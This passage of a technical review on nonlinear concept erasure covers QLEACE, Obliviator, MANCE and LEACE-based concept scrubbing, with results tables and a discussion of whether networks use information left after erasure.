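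QLEACE also needs to know the label of every input it edits, and it can add information about that label. Pixel values, for instance, lie between fixed limits, so images lie inside a box. QLEACE applies a different affine map to each class, which slants the box differently for each one. A flexible enough network can learn to recognise these differences, as some did in the paper's experiments. A label-free version, ALF-QLEACE, applies LEACE and then the same projection to every input. It builds this projection by removing, one at a time, the directions along which some class's covariance differs most from the average. ALF-QLEACE can't add label information, but it leaves some quadratic information behind.

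The covariance projection that Avitan and colleagues applied after LEACE works on the same principle, so their results for 13 language models can test the covariance prediction. On average, the projection removed 98% of the probe's remaining advantage over the majority-class rate for sycophancy, 48% for safety and 27% for gender.

The prediction holds for sycophancy, but only partly for safety and rather poorly for gender. Results also vary widely between models. For safety, the projection reduced the probe's accuracy to the majority-class rate in four models, but only from 83.7% to 82.1% in Llama-3.2-3B.

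Avitan and colleagues report that removing three or more covariance directions did not reduce recovery further. This suggests that most of the remaining information about gender is not in the covariances, which would favour features with matching variances or a shape more complicated than a ring. However, they had 7,200 training examples for each concept from which to estimate a covariance matrix with more than 14 million distinct entries, because each representation has 5,376 coordinates. Estimates this noisy could easily miss a covariance difference spread thinly over many directions.

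### Obliviator: erasing all statistical dependence

A nonlinear eraser may still protect only against linear classifiers. EleutherAI, a research group, derived free-form LEACE, the smallest edit of any form that equalises the class means. It uses the estimated probability of each class given the representation, which can be any function of the representation. Yet it would leave a ring untouched, because the class means of a ring already match.

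Akbari and colleagues set a stricter goal, which is to make the edited representation statistically independent of the label. Their method, Obliviator, minimises a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Imagine searching for a smooth function f of the representation and a function g of the label whose values vary together. If the representation and the label are independent, no such pair exists. HSIC combines the squared strengths of all the separate ways in which functions supplied by two kernels can covary. With n examples, the estimate is

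trace(KHLH) / n²,

where K lists the kernel similarities between every pair of representations, L does the same for the labels, and H subtracts the averages. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, the true value is zero only under independence. For a label of 0 or 1 and a linear kernel on the labels, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)² times the squared maximum mean discrepancy that LEOPARD minimises, where p is the share of inputs labeled 1.

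Kernelized erasure computes kernel features and then edits them. Obliviator edits the representation and then applies the kernel to the result, so it measures the dependence that a later nonlinear probe could use. This problem has no closed-form solution, so Obliviator works in rounds. In each round, a small network edits the representations to depend less on the unwanted label but still depend strongly on the original representations, the round's own inputs and, if researchers supply them, the labels for a task they want to preserve. A further step selects kernel features that have zero covariance with the unwanted label and retain as much of the rest as possible, and these features become the input to the next round.

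Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with up to five other erasers on BERT representations of biographies and tweets. After erasure with the best competitor, the unwanted attribute could still be recovered with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether they had tuned BERT for the task. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance each time. How much erasure hurt task performance depended heavily on how strongly the attribute and the task were correlated. In a controlled test with DeepMoji vectors, they varied the share of "happy" tweets written in African-American English, gave the "sad" tweets the opposite proportions, and erased dialect until probes could recover it with only 55% accuracy.

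| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, erasing dialect barely reduced the ability to predict sentiment, but when the sample was skewed to 80%, it removed most of that ability. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence.

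### MANCE: small steps near natural representations

Obliviator's output can have fewer dimensions than the original representation, so researchers can't always put it back into the network. Avitan and colleagues propose MANCE, a method that keeps the original dimensions. It is based on the idea that representations of natural inputs occupy a small, structured part of the space, and that edits that stay within that part do less damage to other concepts.

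MANCE trains a nonlinear probe for the concept. For each representation, it computes the direction in which the probe's output changes fastest, then finds the nearest unedited representations and the main directions in which they vary. It projects the probe's direction onto these, giving more weight to those along which the neighbours vary more, and shrinks the representation's component along the result. Each step is at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. MANCE repeats this for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and the projection against covariance differences.

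The researchers compared methods under a limit on how much each could lower accuracy on a second task, such as predicting profession when erasing gender. The table gives a new nonlinear probe's average margin above the majority-class rate, across the combinations of model and concept in which a method stayed within the limit. It also gives the number of those combinations in which the probe came within half a point of that rate.

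| Method | Limit of 1 point: above majority class | At chance | Limit of 5 points: above majority class | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the neighbour constraint | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

The gap was widest for gender, where, with a limit of 5 points, MANCE++ brought the probe to chance in 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator in none. The version without the neighbour constraint did much worse than MANCE++, which supports the idea that staying close to natural representations helps.

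These scores probably make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Avitan and colleagues chose each method's best round by its result on the test data, which favours methods with many rounds. The network used to test the erasure was also similar in type to the one MANCE trains against, and the kernel experiments showed that protection against one type of classifier can carry over poorly to another.

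Akbari and colleagues trained an encoder with four hidden layers to erase a concept in a single stage, and the accuracy of their neural-network probes fell to chance. A classifier with a narrow Gaussian kernel still reached about 80% accuracy. When they reduced the same representations to fewer dimensions, the network probes did about as well as the kernel classifier. The original representations had therefore still contained the information, but in a form that the networks had trouble learning. For this reason, they report the highest accuracy from ten classifiers, seven with kernels and three neural networks.

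Saillenfest and Lemberger point to a related weakness in some other nonlinear erasers. These erasers learn invertible functions, which rearrange information without removing any, and training makes the functions only nearly non-invertible. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published in October 2026, also describes existing nonlinear methods as offering limited guarantees of complete erasure.

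### Why success does not reveal how the network stored the concept

Even complete erasure would not show whether a concept was stored as superposed features or as a nonlinear structure. Like the linear erasers, Obliviator and MANCE use only the positions of the representations and their labels, so their results are the same whether those points are described as a circle of weekdays or as seven mutually exclusive linear features.

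Flexible erasers also succeed on concepts stored in different ways. An eraser that can make any two distributions match will erase a ring, a set of overlapping features or a bundle of perpendicular ones. At the extreme, a function that sends every input to the same point erases every concept, however it was stored. A restricted eraser is more informative because it can fail. LEACE can remove only differences in means, a covariance projection can remove only what lies along the directions it flattens, and an eraser fitted to labeled gender cues targets only those cues.

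Erasing gender from the biographies damaged information about profession less in representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model than in those from BERT. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models separate gender and profession better. The result doesn't show what shape the encoding takes, because a network could separate the two using different directions or different curves.

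The success of MANCE's neighbour constraint could reflect either curved structure or sparse linear features. Avitan and colleagues estimated that the representations in their sycophancy data vary locally in only 34 to 53 dimensions, which they describe as consistent with a curved, low-dimensional structure. Sparse linear features would give a similar estimate. If about 40 graded features are active on an input, small changes in their values move the representation in about 40 directions, even if the network stores 100,000 features in total.

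## Whether the network uses what is left

A network's later layers receive the same representations as a probe, but training has already fixed how they respond to them. If those layers use the information left after erasure, it is part of how the network works. If only a probe can find that information, the probe may be computing the concept itself, as it can when the labels are the exclusive-or of two features.

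Whether the network uses what is left matters most for the nonlinear-structure explanation, because a ring or curve that no later layer uses could just be an accident of geometry. It matters less for the explanation based on several correlated features, because a network can use one feature for pronouns and another for first names without ever combining them into "gender".

We can measure how much the network uses the leftover information by comparing three losses. Let L₀ be the model's loss with no edit, L₁ its loss after linear erasure, and L₂ its loss after the leftover information is erased too. If the edits damage nothing else, L₁ − L₀ reflects the model's reliance on linearly decodable information, and L₂ − L₁ reflects its reliance on the leftover information.

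### Scrubbing parts of speech from language models

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues suggested that linear erasure might be enough for deep networks, a claim about what networks use rather than what a probe can recover. They also conjectured that, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated, any edit that stops every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept will destroy other information too. In the worst case, a representation could hold a concept in encrypted form, which neither a probe nor the network could practically decode.

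Concept scrubbing tests how much a language model relies on linear information about a concept by applying LEACE at every layer. It fits an eraser to the first layer's representations, edits them, runs the next layer on the result, and fits a new eraser there. The erasers are fitted in this order because each edit changes what later layers receive. This also allows the procedure to remove a concept that a layer has made linear again. In the example of three directions at 120° with exactly one active feature, a layer that computed the absolute value of the remaining coordinate would restore a linear signal, and the next eraser would remove it.

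The concept was part of speech, and an automatic tagger labeled each token. Belrose and colleagues fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and measured the loss on another 4.2 million. As a control, they projected out a random subspace with as many dimensions as LEACE removed. They also tried SAL, an earlier linear eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The table gives the loss in bits per byte.

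| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
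| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random erasure hardly changed the loss, while LEACE at least doubled it for every model. This is good evidence that the models relied on linear information about parts of speech. It gives little evidence about whether they used the information that remained, because the experiment measured L₁ − L₀ and had no condition that also removed nonlinear information. The remaining information clearly couldn't replace what LEACE removed, but the models had learned to identify parts of speech with the linear signal present, and their weights were fixed, so they couldn't adapt to its removal.

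A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that it matters whether the classifier adapts to the erasure. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies, then used a linear classifier to predict profession. For each profession, they measured the difference between how often the classifier recognised men and women in that profession, and they took the root mean square of these differences. With the original classifier, erasure lowered this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they trained a new classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, and accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%.

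So a classifier trained only to predict profession learned to use gender information that LEACE had left behind. Linear gender information remaining within each profession would be enough to produce such a gap, so the information need not be stored nonlinearly.

### Training networks on erased images

In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Lucia Quirke and Nora Belrose went further and let whole networks adapt. They removed simple information about what each picture shows from the images in three standard datasets, then trained classifiers from scratch on the edited images. They measured difficulty by description length, here the area under the curve of validation loss against training set size. A lower value means the network learned from fewer examples.

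The table gives description lengths for the CIFAR-10 dataset after the researchers standardised every pixel. Besides LEACE and QLEACE, they tried a gradient-based method that adjusts the images directly until the class means and covariances nearly match, while penalising large changes from the originals.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
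| LeNet (small convolutional) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

Quirke and Belrose report that LEACE slowed learning in every architecture, although the difference for ConvNeXt in this table is within the margin of error. Widening feedforward networks beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 units didn't make the edited images easier to learn. But the networks still learned, so they must have used information other than the class means. The gradient-based edits made learning even harder, which suggests that the networks had also been using covariance differences.

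QLEACE slowed learning in most of the feedforward networks more than LEACE did. ConvNeXt and Swin also learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss fell sharply and ended up lower than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. The networks had learned to use the label information that QLEACE's class-specific maps can add. Even simple networks could do this on the CIFARNet dataset, where QLEACE backfired on every feedforward network with two or three layers.

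In most settings, networks learned faster after ALF-QLEACE, the label-free version, than after LEACE, even though ALF-QLEACE starts by applying LEACE. Quirke and Belrose suspect that removing the directions with very different variances works like data augmentation, which varies training images to help a network generalise. Faster learning after quadratic erasure is therefore not evidence that networks ignore covariances.

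These experiments show that networks can learn to use the information that linear erasure leaves, but not that a trained network uses what is left in its own representations. The experiments edited pixels, where nobody would expect "ship" to be a direction.

The experiments grew out of earlier evidence that networks learn to use class means first, then covariances, and only later more complicated statistics. If later layers learn to use the activations of earlier layers in the same order, they should rely on nonlinear information mainly where the linear signal is missing or too weak. Belrose and colleagues worried that scrubbing a concept from a model throughout its training might lead the optimiser to encode it nonlinearly. The solver of the BlueDot puzzle saw something similar on a small scale, when a penalty on linear codes for "country" produced a nonlinear one.

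### Class shape in a protein model

There is one reported measurement of a trained model using the information that remains in its representations after linear erasure. The model is ESM-2, a protein language model. Proteins are chains of amino acids, or residues, and ESM-2 predicts hidden residues from the others. Parts of the chain fold into helices or flat strands, called secondary structure. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, linear projections can identify secondary structure in the representations of an earlier model from the same family, so there is a linear signal to erase.

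The measurement comes from a reader's comment on work by d_model, a group whose language-model agents invented erasers that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes. The reader first removed the difference between class means in ESM-2, then tried an edit modelled on QLEACE, which also targets the shape of each class. The second edit lowered ESM-2's likelihood for the true residue by 2%. The reader concluded that the model still uses the shape of the helix and strand classes.

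This comes close to measuring L₂ − L₁, but the comment doesn't specify whether the 2% is relative to the unedited model or to the model with equal class means. It also doesn't mention a control, such as an edit of the same size fitted to shuffled labels. The effect is also small. If 2% is a relative drop, it amounts to about 0.03 bits per residue, compared with the 4.3 bits needed to choose among 20 equally likely amino acids. Almost any edit to a network's representations does some harm, so without a control this is weak evidence that ESM-2 uses class shape.

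### Do models treat feature directions differently?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied the network's use of features without erasing anything. Superposed features call for error correction, which should make a network respond strongly to changes along a feature's direction and weakly to changes along directions that mix several features.

To test this, they rotated the layer 2 representation of the last token in short web excerpts towards a chosen direction, without changing its length. They then measured how far the representation moved at the second-to-last layer. Rotations had almost no effect until they reached a threshold size. For each pair of directions, they measured this threshold along each direction alone and along mixtures of the two.

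Let a and b be the two components of a mixture, each as a fraction of the amount that breaks through on its own. The researchers fitted the boundary of the plateau with the curve

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, only the total size of the change matters, so a mixture of directions has the same effect as a single direction of the same size. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to be larger to have the same effect.

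In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for directions that separate the means of contrasting prompts, including prompts that differ in gender, and 2.28 for directions from a sparse autoencoder. For three controls, p was between 2.03 and 2.05: random directions, the main axes of variation, and differences between unrelated prompts. The result for contrasting prompts held in five other language models. As the researchers rotated the contrasting-prompt directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2.

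So models respond more to single candidate features than to mixtures, but the difference is modest. By the formula above, an even mixture has to be 2^(½ − 1/p) times as large as a single direction, which is 1.06 times when p is 2.42. The true effect may be bigger, because inexact feature directions can lower p. In a small artificial network with known features, p fell from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones.

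The test didn't involve an erased concept, and the researchers note that superposition isn't the only possible explanation for their measurements. Natural representations may lie on a low-dimensional surface, and later layers may push small displacements back towards it, which would fit the nonlinear-structure explanation at least as well. A value of p above 2 doesn't establish that a direction is a feature, because a search for directions with high values also found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

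The plateaus complicate any test of whether the network uses what is left. If small changes have almost no effect downstream, an eraser could remove a small leftover that the network does use and barely change the output.

### Damage from unnatural representations

Large edits can make the network seem to rely on the concept more than it does. They can produce representations that no natural input would produce, and later layers may then fail for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

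Even the smallest possible affine edit can do this. Take the three directions at 120° again, with exactly one feature active on each input, and suppose the next layer reads each feature by taking the dot product with its direction and applying a ReLU. Before erasure, the active feature reads 1 and the others read 0. LEACE for feature 1 moves the inputs that have it to the origin, where all three features read 0. If the features were languages, the next layer would receive an activation that represents no language, which never occurred in training. The edit also lowers the reading of feature 2 from 1 to 0.75 on inputs that have it, although the eraser targeted feature 1.

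Concept scrubbing shows signs of such damage. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models had a higher loss than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing grammatical information shouldn't make a model worse than that, so the edits must have made its predictions actively misleading. After SAL, all seven models had a higher loss than this predictor. Belrose and colleagues concluded that SAL harms other useful features more than LEACE does, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech. The same reasoning applies to LEACE, because the experiment can't determine how much unrelated damage it causes.

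The random control doesn't settle this because it matches only the number of dimensions removed. Projecting out k random dimensions from a d-dimensional space removes k/d of a vector's squared length on average, or about 0.4% for 17 dimensions out of 4,096. The directions that separate parts of speech may account for a much larger share. A fairer control would also match the size of the edit.

The choice of eraser can also change where a network seems to use a concept. In BERT, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer at a time and measured how well the model then predicted hidden words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of 768 dimensions but still left the concept linearly detectable, and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had only a mild effect before layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. MANCE constrains edits to stay close to natural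 representations, which should reduce unrelated damage but can't rule it out.

Behaviour that survives linear erasure is better evidence of use than behaviour that disappears after a further edit, because damage can easily destroy an ability but is unlikely to preserve one. For gender, one could apply LEACE at a middle layer, at every position in a biography, and check whether the model still continues with the right pronoun. If it did so more often than chance, later layers would have to be using gender information that LEACE had left. Belrose and colleagues called for behavioural tests on concepts narrower than part of speech.
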